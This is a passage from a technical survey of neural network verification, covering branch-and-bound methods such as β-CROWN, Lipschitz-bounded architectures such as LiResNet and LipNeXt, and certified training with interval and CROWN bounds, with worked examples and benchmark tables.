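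Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add the constraint to the linear bound through a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since z1 is never negative in this case, subtracting βz1 from the right-hand side leaves a valid lower bound:

margin ≥ (0.25 − β)x1 + (1.75 − β)x2 + 1.35.

Subtracting βz1 raises the function outside the case, where z1 is negative, and lowers it only inside. With β = 0.25, the minimum over the square rises from −0.4 to −0.15. No other β gives a higher minimum, so the verifier still has to split this case on z2.

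For a case z ≤ 0, the verifier adds βz instead. Each split neuron has its own multiplier, which changes that neuron's coefficient during backward substitution. The verifier improves the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. As with α-CROWN, the resulting bound can match or beat that of a linear program, which here includes the split constraints.

The multipliers also help discard impossible cases. After several splits, there may be no input that satisfies all the constraints. Increasing the multipliers can then push the lower bound above zero. Without them, the verifier might split every neuron and still fail to discard such a case, so it would not be complete.

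β-CROWN suits GPUs because every case requires the same matrix multiplications with different numbers, so one GPU can bound many cases at the same time. Linear programming solvers are hard to parallelise in this way. Wang and colleagues report that on a common set of CIFAR-10 problems, branch and bound with β-CROWN was up to a thousand times as fast as with linear programs. If time runs out, the lowest bound among the cases is still a valid bound for the whole ball.

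Even with these multipliers, a split occasionally makes the bound worse, because gradient ascent may not find the best slopes. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, measured how often this happens in α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on α-CROWN and β-CROWN. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, between 0.1% and 3.4% of splits lowered the bound.

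Because the bound nearly always rises along a path through the tree, a verifier need not compute it after every split. Ren and colleagues add several splits at once, increasing the number until the bound becomes positive, and then search backwards for the first point where it was positive. In a second version, they predict that point from how fast the bound is rising. Skipping the cases in between reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

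### Cutting planes and clipping

The verifier needs fewer splits when the bounds for each case are tighter, and cutting planes can tighten them. A cutting plane is a linear constraint that holds for every input in the ball but removes part of the relaxation. In the small network, h2 − h1 ≤ 2 is a cutting plane. With the constant 2.1, it implies that the margin is at least 0.1, so the verifier would not need to split.

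*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, the first bound propagation method that accepts any linear cutting plane. It gives each cutting plane a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for splits. The cutting planes come from a mixed-integer solver, which routinely generates them for its own search. GCP-CROWN can use them without waiting for the solver to finish the whole problem.

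BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues published in 2024, derives cutting planes from the branch-and-bound search itself. Suppose the verifier has certified the case in which neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. No adversarial example can have that combination, so the verifier can exclude it everywhere else in the tree. In terms of the on/off variables of mixed-integer programming, the constraint is

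a₁ + (1 − a₂) ≤ 1.

Some inputs in the ball may violate this constraint, but the verifier has already certified them. A constraint that involves fewer neurons excludes more combinations, so BICCOS also looks for neurons it can leave out.

Clip-and-Verify uses the split constraints to shrink the region of inputs. In the small network, the case z1 ≤ 0 means that x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Since x2 is at least −1, x1 can be at most 1, and since x1 is at least 0, x2 can be at most 0. This shrinks the square [0, 2] × [−1, 1] to [0, 1] × [−1, 0], a quarter of its area. There, z2 lies between 0 and 2, so the second neuron is stable and the margin is 2.1 − z2, which is at least 0.1. Recomputing the bounds on the smaller square certifies this case without another split.

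The method works whether the verifier splits inputs or neurons. In its entry in the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team says the method more than halved both the problem size and the total running time in verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a control system is stable.

α,β-CROWN combines β-CROWN with the cutting planes of GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it also uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, with values of l and u from α-CROWN.

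### Choosing what to split

The order of splits can change the size of the tree. In the modified small network, splitting on z2 first requires three bounds, one for the whole ball and one for each case. Splitting on z1 first requires five, even with clipping, because the case z1 ≥ 0 needs a second split. In larger networks, a poor choice near the top of the tree makes the verifier repeat similar work in many branches.

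A simple rule called BaBSR uses the current bounds to estimate how much splitting each neuron would improve the result, then splits the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses BaBSR to select a few candidates, then computes the actual bounds for each split. Other researchers train a model to choose the neuron; *Learning to Split* (2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning.

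In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look two splits ahead instead of one. For each candidate neuron, their method tries both cases, splits each of them again and scores the results. This is slow, so they switch to a faster rule after the first five levels or rounds of the search, where a good choice saves the most work.

The score should favour splits that help in both cases, since the verifier has to settle both. One of their scores counts how many other neurons become stable. If a neurons become stable in one case and b in the other, the score is

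ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that stabilises five neurons in each case scores 2.3, while a split that stabilises nine neurons in one case and one neuron in the other scores 0.8.

Davis and colleagues added lookahead to two verifiers. α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, solved only two more problems out of 1,072 with lookahead, but it was 15% to 24% faster on average, depending on the network, on problems that required branch and bound. Results varied more in Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors. With BaBSR as the faster rule, lookahead increased the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 out of 235 on one benchmark, but made little difference on the larger MNIST networks. Lookahead can slow down easy problems, one of which took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2. A hard problem took 66 seconds instead of 538.

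Trying out splits can also reveal facts that hold for the whole problem. If a neuron's input is positive in both cases of a trial split, it is positive everywhere, and the verifier never has to split that neuron. Marabou uses such findings, which saved an average of 33 seconds per solved problem on one benchmark but made no difference on another.

### Making the same function harder to verify

Comparing trained networks cannot fully isolate the effect of unstable neurons, because the networks also compute different functions. ReluSplitter removes this difference by rewriting a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the outputs stay the same for every input. The 2026 competition included a set of problems made this way.

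The following identity shows how such a rewriting can work. For any number t,

z = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t.

If z is greater than t, the first ReLU equals z − t and the second is 0. If z is less than t, the first is 0 and the second equals t − z. Both sides are equal in either case. If z ranges from l to u and t lies strictly between l and u, both new neurons are unstable, even if the original neuron was always on.

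In the small network with the constant 2.1, both neurons are always on at radius 0.4, so linear bounds are exact and give a minimum margin of 1.3. Throughout this ball h2 equals z2, and replacing h2 with the expression above for t = 1 leaves the margin unchanged at every input in the ball. However, the inputs of the two new neurons range from −0.8 to 0.8, and the best linear bound falls to 0.9. One split recovers the exact value, because the two new neurons switch at the same point. If a rewriting adds many such pairs with different switching points, each pair may need its own split, and the number of cases can double with each split.

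## Lipschitz bounds from the weights

The verifiers described so far run a new analysis for every image. A Lipschitz bound is a single number, computed once for the whole network, that limits how fast the network's margin can change as the input changes. With that number, one evaluation of the network gives both the prediction and a certified radius. The bound is usually far too large to be useful for ordinarily trained networks, so researchers have designed networks that keep it small.

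### From margin to radius

The Lipschitz constant of the margin m is the smallest number K for which

|m(x′) − m(x)| ≤ K‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of inputs. The margin at x′ is then at least m(x) − K‖x′ − x‖, which is positive as long as

‖x′ − x‖ < m(x)/K.

Therefore, no perturbation smaller than m(x)/K can change the prediction. An upper bound on K also gives a valid certificate, but with a smaller radius. With several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the ratios m_j(x)/K_j.

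Many methods bound the Lipschitz constant L of the whole score vector rather than that of the margin. The margin can change faster than the score vector, because a perturbation may lower one score and raise another. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the subject, gives the margin's constant as √2·L for the ℓ2 norm and 2L for the ℓ∞ norm.

A large margin alone does not show that a network is robust. In one example, an ordinary ResNet-56 classified a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The network's Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least 146, and no Lipschitz certificate for this image can exceed 0.07. A network built to have a small constant had a certified radius of 0.24.

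### Multiplying the layers' norms

If one function stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. Szegedy and colleagues applied this rule to neural networks in 2013. ReLU never increases a distance, so

K ≤ ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ · ‖W⁽²⁾‖ ⋯ ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖,

where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it lengthens a vector. For the margin, the last matrix is the difference between two rows of output weights. In ℓ2, the norm is the matrix's largest singular value. In ℓ∞, it is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, as *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) explains.

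In the small network, the first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the margin at (1, 0) is 2.5:

| Norm | First layer | Last layer | Bound on K | Certified radius | True limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| ℓ2 | √2 | √2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.27 |

The ℓ∞ bound is twice the true constant of 2 because the product, like IBP, does not account for both neurons depending on the same two inputs.

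The ℓ2 bound equals the true constant because the first weight matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, so it stretches every direction by √2, including the one to which the last layer is most sensitive. The certified radius is still slightly smaller than the distance to the nearest input with zero margin, (1.25, −1.25), because the margin does not fall at the maximum rate all the way to zero. Straight down from (1, 0), it falls at a rate of 2 until x2 = −1, where the first neuron switches off, and then at a rate of 1.

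Ordinary weight matrices stretch some directions much more than others, and the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer doubles x1 and halves x2, and the second layer halves the first entry and doubles the second. Together they return the input unchanged, but the product of their norms is 4. Multiplying the norms across ten such pairs gives a bound of about a million for a function whose Lipschitz constant is 1. *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that the Lipschitz constant itself can also grow exponentially with depth.

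Szegedy and colleagues computed norms between 2.75 and 11 for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Their product is about 790,000, excluding the normalisation layers. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) reports a larger product for AlexNet, 36.2 million. With that constant, a margin of 10 certifies an ℓ2 radius of less than 0.0000003, while one intensity step in a single 8-bit pixel value is about 0.004. SeqLip, a method that accounts for how the most stretched directions of neighbouring layers line up, lowered the estimate to 5.45 million. The same paper proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard.

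To keep the bound small, Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising the norms during training.

### Constants for one neighbourhood

A single Lipschitz constant for all inputs must be at least as large as the function's steepest slope, even if that slope occurs far from the input being certified. Suppose a classifier with one input has a margin of 1 for x ≥ 1, and the margin falls linearly to −1 as x decreases from 1 to 0.9. The global constant is 20, so it certifies a radius of only 0.05 at x = 3, even though the margin is constant within a distance of 2 of that point.

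Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, use a local constant K(R), which covers only the ball of radius R around x. The certified radius is

min(m(x)/K(R), R).

The limit R is necessary because K(R) does not apply outside the ball. A larger R raises this limit but may also raise K(R), so they find the best R by binary search. In the example above, R = 2 gives a certified radius of 2. Their proof assumes a differentiable function, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extends the result to ReLU networks.

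For networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko bound each neuron's slope over the ball and combine these bounds for every pair of neurons. They tested networks with 1,024 hidden neurons and a smooth version of ReLU. For networks trained without regularisation, the radius certified with the global constant averaged 69% of the radius certified with the local bound on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10. With dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, it averaged 13% on CIFAR-10.

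The computation needed for their local bound grows quickly with depth. They also concluded that certificates from global constants would be "too coarse to be useful" for deep networks. That is true of networks trained in the ordinary way, but a network trained to have a small global constant can avoid the problem.

### LipSDP

LipSDP, introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), computes a tighter global ℓ2 bound with a semidefinite program. It compares two arbitrary inputs. Let Δx be the difference between them, and let Δz and Δh be the resulting differences in a neuron's input and output. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so Δh lies between 0 and Δz, and

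Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0.

LipSDP gives each neuron i a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest K for which

K²‖Δx‖² − (Δm)² ≥ Σ 2λᵢ Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ)

holds for all values of Δx and the Δhᵢ. In a real network the right-hand side is never negative, so |Δm| is at most K‖Δx‖. Every term is quadratic, so the inequality amounts to requiring that a certain matrix be positive semidefinite.

In the example of two layers that double and halve opposite entries, with a ReLU between them, the norm product is 4. LipSDP finds the exact constant, 1, by giving the first neuron a weight of ¼ and the second a weight of 4. In the small network, the bound of 2 is already exact, so LipSDP cannot improve on it.

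The original paper offers several versions. Using one weight per layer is faster but less accurate than using one per neuron. A third version, which also couples different neurons, appeared to be the most accurate, but other researchers found counterexamples to it. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) avoids these counterexamples by using only one weight per neuron.

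The time to solve such programs can grow with the cube of the number of neurons. Cutting the network into pieces of a few layers and multiplying their constants is faster but loses some accuracy. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) instead split the large matrix condition into smaller ones that are together equivalent to it (*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*). Methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than norm products, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

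### Layers with constant 1

A better estimate cannot help if the network's true Lipschitz constant is large. Dividing all the scores by the constant does not help either, because the margin shrinks by the same factor. The network has to learn large margins while its constant stays small. The usual approach is to give every layer a constant of at most 1, so that the simple product bound is also at most 1.

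Dividing each weight matrix by its norm would give it norm 1, but every direction except the most stretched one would shrink from layer to layer, and the margins would shrink too. An orthogonal matrix Q, for which QᵀQ = I, preserves all lengths. The product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so multiplying these layers' norms gives the exact norm of their product at any depth.

Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal. *Parseval Networks* adds a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and I, but this only brings the weights close to orthogonal. Most later designs train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the layer from it using a formula that guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The table follows Brau and colleagues. In it, S = θ − θᵀ, and D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the sums of the absolute values in each row of θᵀθ.

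| Design | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | exp(S) = I + S + S²/2 + … | Orthogonal matrix |
| Cayley | (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹ | Orthogonal matrix |
| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, where θ has fewer columns than rows | Orthogonal matrix |
| AOL | θD^(−1/2) | Matrix with norm at most 1 |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b) | Whole layer with constant at most 1 |

For a 2 × 2 matrix, S has zeros on its diagonal and −t and t off the diagonal. SOC then gives a rotation by t radians, and Cayley gives a rotation by 2·arctan(t) in the other direction. The Cayley rotation can approach a half turn but never reach it. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states more generally that the Cayley formula cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue.

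AOL scales down the columns of θ just enough to guarantee a norm of at most 1. If the columns are at right angles to each other, the rescaled matrix is orthogonal. In practice, AOL and SLL layers become nearly orthogonal during training.

Convolutional layers are harder because the corresponding matrix is very large. Cayley and BRO use a Fourier transform, which splits a convolution into one small matrix per frequency. SOC applies convolutions repeatedly instead of computing the powers of S, and it has to do this for every input, even after training.

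### Replacing ReLU

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it maps all negative inputs to 0, so the product of the layers' norms can overestimate the network's Lipschitz constant. For example, the function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its two weight layers each have an ℓ2 norm of √2, so the product is 2. Scaling each layer to norm 1 turns the function into |x|/2, which halves the margin.

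MinMax avoids this loss by replacing each pair of values with the larger and the smaller of the two. This only changes their order, so the length of the vector stays the same. To compute |x|, the first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2. MinMax turns them into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. The result is |x|, and both weight layers have norm 1. GroupSort sorts larger groups of values in the same way.

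Brau and colleagues report a proof that GroupSort networks with suitably limited weights can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The proof applies to the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to ℓ2. A more recent theorem shows that ReLU can be enough if the layers also have shortcuts, as SLL layers do. For example, an SLL layer with one input, θ = 1 and b = 0 computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0.

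### GloRo and LiResNet

GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021, does not force any layer to have a constant of 1. It computes the norm product during training and adds an artificial class to the network's output. That class's score is the highest that

f_i(x) + εK_i

reaches for any rival class i, where K_i is the bound for the margin over that class. If the original prediction still has the highest score, it is certified at radius ε. Training treats the artificial class as a wrong answer, which encourages the network to increase its margins and reduce its constants. In the small network at ℓ2 radius 1, the predicted class scores 3.5 and the artificial class 1 + 2 = 3, so the prediction is certified.

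*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou et al., 2023) adapts GloRo to residual networks. A standard residual block computes x + g(x), where g contains several layers, and the simplest bound on its Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of g. This bound can be very loose. If g(x) = −0.5x, the bound is 1.5 but the true constant is 0.5. The paper's network, LiResNet, uses a single convolution for g, so the whole block is linear. A program can then merge the shortcut into the convolution and estimate the norm of the merged layer directly. Activations such as MinMax come between the blocks.

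They also changed the training loss. GloRo's artificial class penalizes only the strongest rival class, which may be different the next time the image is used in training. On Tiny-ImageNet, with its 200 classes, the strongest rival changed from one epoch (pass through the training data) to the next for more than 30% of images during the first 100 epochs. The new loss, EMMA, raises the scores of all rivals at once, using for each the radius that the network currently certifies against that class, up to a maximum of ε. Training can thus focus on correct predictions first and on robustness later.

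The results below are for ℓ2 radius 36/255, the usual test in this field. It allows a change of 36 intensity levels to one pixel value, or of one level to each of 1,296 values. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy changed with depth as follows:

| Blocks | Convolutional network | Usual residual network | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | Training failed | 60.1% | 66.6% |

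LiResNet also gave the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its certified accuracy was 35.0% and its clean accuracy was 45.6%. Hu and colleagues certified all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute. Randomized smoothing certifies more images, but it needs far more computation and gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### The ℓ∞ norm

These designs control the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. An ℓ2 certificate also covers an ℓ∞ ball, but the ball's radius is smaller by a factor of √n for an input with n entries. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55, so a certificate at ℓ2 radius 36/255 covers an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.65/255, less than one intensity step.

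Limiting the ℓ∞ norm of each layer directly does not work as well. Only matrices that reorder a vector's entries and change their signs preserve all ℓ∞ lengths. Unlike rotations, these matrices do not form a continuous family that training could search. Any other matrix with norm 1 shrinks some perturbations, and the product bound can then be loose, as in the small network.

ℓ∞-distance networks do without weighted sums. Each neuron stores a vector w and outputs ‖h − w‖∞ + b, where h is the previous layer's output. By the triangle inequality, moving h by ε changes this distance by at most ε, so every layer has an ℓ∞ constant of at most 1, whatever its weights. The certified radius is half the difference between the two highest scores. Training is difficult, however, because a neuron's output depends only on the entry where h and w differ most. For each training example, the gradient therefore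 usually reaches just one of the neuron's stored values.

### LipNeXt

Formulas like SOC's and Cayley's add computation to every training step, which has kept these networks small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) removed most of this extra computation and trained networks with 1 and 2 billion parameters.

LipNeXt starts from orthogonal matrices and changes them only by rotation. For a weight matrix X with gradient G, a basic step of size η works as follows:

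1. Compute A = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2. This keeps the part of the gradient that rotates X and drops the part that would stretch it.
2. Replace X with X·exp(−ηA). The exponential is orthogonal, for the same reason as in SOC, so the new matrix is orthogonal as well.

Computing the matrix exponential exactly would be too slow, but the steps are small, so the first few terms of the series I + B + B²/2 + B³/6 + …, where B = −ηA, are accurate enough. LipNeXt stops after B²/2 if the norm of B is below 0.05, adds one or two more terms for larger steps, and computes the full exponential only if the norm is at least 1. An update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

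Small errors still build up, so once per epoch the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. It also returns at regular intervals to earlier weights and applies only half the rotation accumulated since then, which stabilises training. Leaving out either step lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

The second change concerns how the network combines neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues state that a convolution on a single channel, with opposite edges of the image joined, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. Their printed proof has a gap, and the claim can fail when the kernel is as wide as the image. For example, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) preserves distances on a ring of three pixels. But the claim holds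 for kernels up to half the image's width. To preserve distances, a kernel must be at right angles to every shifted copy of itself. If it had two or more non-zero entries, some shift would make only the first and last of them overlap. Their product would not be zero, so the kernel and that copy would not be at right angles.

LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel (one sixteenth in each of the four directions), and undoes the mixing with Rᵀ. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 73.2% with a quarter of the channels shifted, 67.4% with all of them shifted, and 53.6% with none.

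The design borrows from Transformers but leaves out attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies parts of the input by each other, so its output can change at an unlimited rate. Substitutes with a finite constant exist, but none was competitive in LiResNet's experiments.

The next table compares LipNeXt with earlier networks on CIFAR-10, all trained without artificially generated images. LiResNet's figures come from a later training recipe.

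| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
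| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

BRONet is a 2025 design built from BRO layers. AOL and SLL still certify the most images at the largest radius, but their clean accuracy is much lower. The larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated training images, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii. BRO layers trained with such images reached 87.2% clean accuracy and certified 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5%.

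On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, so the clean accuracies differ:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, for radius 1 | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
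| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LiResNet has 86 million parameters, according to its paper. At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt certifies 8.2 percentage points more images than LiResNet and has more than twice its clean accuracy. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt certifies only 0.5 points more images than BRONet trained with generated images, although it has more than 20 times as many parameters. Its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher than BRONet's.

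Training remained practical despite the model's size. On one machine with eight H100 GPUs, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for the LipNeXt with 1 billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet. LipNeXt can use 16-bit numbers, whereas LiResNet's training sometimes overflowed at that precision and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers. But low precision makes the weights less exactly orthogonal, and the certificate depends on their orthogonality.

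To see how accuracy depends on size, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at radius 1.

| Width, with 32 layers | Accuracy | Layers, with width 2,048 | Accuracy | Layers × width, with 1 billion parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5%, 22.9% | 8 | 30.7%, 22.4% | 8 × 8,192 | 49.5%, 28.6% |
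| 1,456 | 43.5%, 24.5% | 16 | 43.5%, 24.7% | 16 × 5,792 | 50.4%, 29.2% |
| 2,048 | 45.8%, 26.2% | 32 | 45.8%, 26.2% | 32 × 4,096 | 51.7%, 30.0% |
| 2,896 | 48.5%, 28.2% | 64 | 47.0%, 26.9% | 64 × 2,896 | 51.2%, 29.6% |
| 4,096 | 51.7%, 30.0% | 128 | 47.5%, 26.8% | 128 × 2,048 | 50.1%, 28.9% |

Certified accuracy rises with width by about 1.8 points each time the number of parameters doubles, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stops helping at about 64 layers. At 1 billion parameters, 32 layers does best, but only by a small margin. The network with 128 layers and width 2,048 appears twice in the table, with certified accuracies of 26.8% and 28.9%, so gaps of one or two points may not mean much.

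## Training networks so that the bounds are tight

A network that withstands attacks can still be almost impossible to certify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 on adversarial examples at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. It classified 88% of clean test images correctly, and 73% under a strong suite of attacks. Branch and bound, with up to ten minutes per image, certified 1.2% of the first 500 images. Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective, so that gradient descent finds weights for which those bounds are tight. The resulting networks are far easier to certify but classify fewer clean images correctly.

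### The worst-case loss

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. In terms of the margins m_j of the correct class over each rival class j, it is

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)),

which falls whenever a margin rises. Robust training would minimise the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation ball, but finding that maximum is as hard as exact verification. The loss at an adversarial example is only a lower bound on it, so adversarial training can push this lower bound down while the true maximum stays high.

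Certified training replaces each margin in the loss with the verifier's lower bound on it. Wong and Kolter showed that the resulting loss is at least as high as the loss at any input in the ball, so minimising it also limits the true maximum. Training software can differentiate the bounds, so gradient descent works as usual.

The small network shows how this changes the weights. Let b be the weight of x1 in both hidden neurons, so that z1 = b·x1 + x2 and z2 = b·x1 − x2. The original network has b = 1. At radius 1:

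- the IBP lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 2b;
- the true minimum is 0.5 for every b of 0.5 or more.

Lowering b from 1 to 0.5 raises the IBP bound from −0.5 to 0.5, which is exact, and leaves the margin at (1, 0) unchanged. Adversarial training would not make this change, because the two contributions of b cancel at the worst-case input (2, −1), so the gradient with respect to b is zero there.

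Setting every weight to zero would also make the bounds exact, but the network would then return the same class for every input. Training has to balance tight bounds against the network's ability to tell inputs apart.

Training on the bounds also makes neurons stable. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, estimated the share of unstable neurons by sampling 50 inputs from each ball. On MNIST at radius 0.1, an IBP-trained network had about a third as many unstable neurons as a network trained on strong attacks. Some neurons become stable by switching off, which leaves the network with less capacity.

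### From linear bounds to intervals

Wong and Kolter trained networks on the linear bounds from their dual network. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) says such bounds can make training hundreds of times slower, because every hidden neuron needs its own backward pass.

They also noticed that these bounds restrict the weights too much. They trained a small MNIST network on a faster version of Wong and Kolter's bound while raising the radius from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. The norm of the second layer never grew. It began to shrink at a radius of about 0.2, and the share of images without a certificate began to rise at about the same time.

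Gowal and colleagues used the much faster interval bounds instead. The intervals are so loose at first that training on them alone often diverges. Gowal and colleagues therefore increased ε gradually from 0 and mixed in the loss on the clean image:

κ · L(clean) + (1 − κ) · L(IBP bounds).

The weight κ falls from 1 to 0.5 as ε grows. Increasing ε originally took hundreds of epochs. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* shortened this phase with better starting weights, a normalisation step before each ReLU, and a penalty that controls which neurons switch on or off.

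On an IBP-trained network, intervals can give better bounds than methods that are usually much tighter. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network this way for radius 0.3. IBP certified 89% of the test images, CROWN 35%, and Wong and Kolter's bound 2%. The same happens on the small network with b = 0.5. IBP gives the exact bound of 0.5, but CROWN uses a slope of 1 for the lower bound on both neurons and gives only 0.17. Optimising these slopes, as α-CROWN does, recovers 0.5.

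### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of bound in CROWN-IBP. It takes the ranges of the hidden neurons from IBP and runs CROWN's backward substitution only from the output, once per class. The training loss uses a weighted average of two lower bounds on each margin:

(1 − β) · IBP bound + β · CROWN-IBP bound.

CROWN-IBP trains on a weighted average of two lower bounds, with weight β on the bound from linear relaxation and 1 − β on the bound from interval arithmetic. The average is a valid lower bound because both of its parts are. Training usually starts with β = 1, when the interval bounds are loosest, and lowers β to 0 as the perturbation radius ε grows. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout.

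At that radius, CROWN-IBP raised certified accuracy from 44% with IBP training to 54%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, CROWN-IBP raised it from 91.8% to 93.0%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, its certified accuracy was 33%.

### Why tighter relaxations train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter bounds trained worse networks, even though they overstate the worst-case loss by less. They trained the same convolutional MNIST network with each of five relaxations, then certified each trained network at radius 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it. They scored each relaxation's tightness by the area under its curve of certified accuracy against radius, measured on an ordinarily trained network.

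| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | No |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | No |

The hBox relaxation treats stable neurons exactly and uses intervals for unstable ones, so its bounds are never looser than IBP's. Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with a perfect training algorithm, a relaxation that is never looser than another could not give lower certified accuracy. The best weights for IBP, for example, would do at least as well with hBox. When training with hBox does give lower certified accuracy, it must therefore be because gradient descent finds worse weights.

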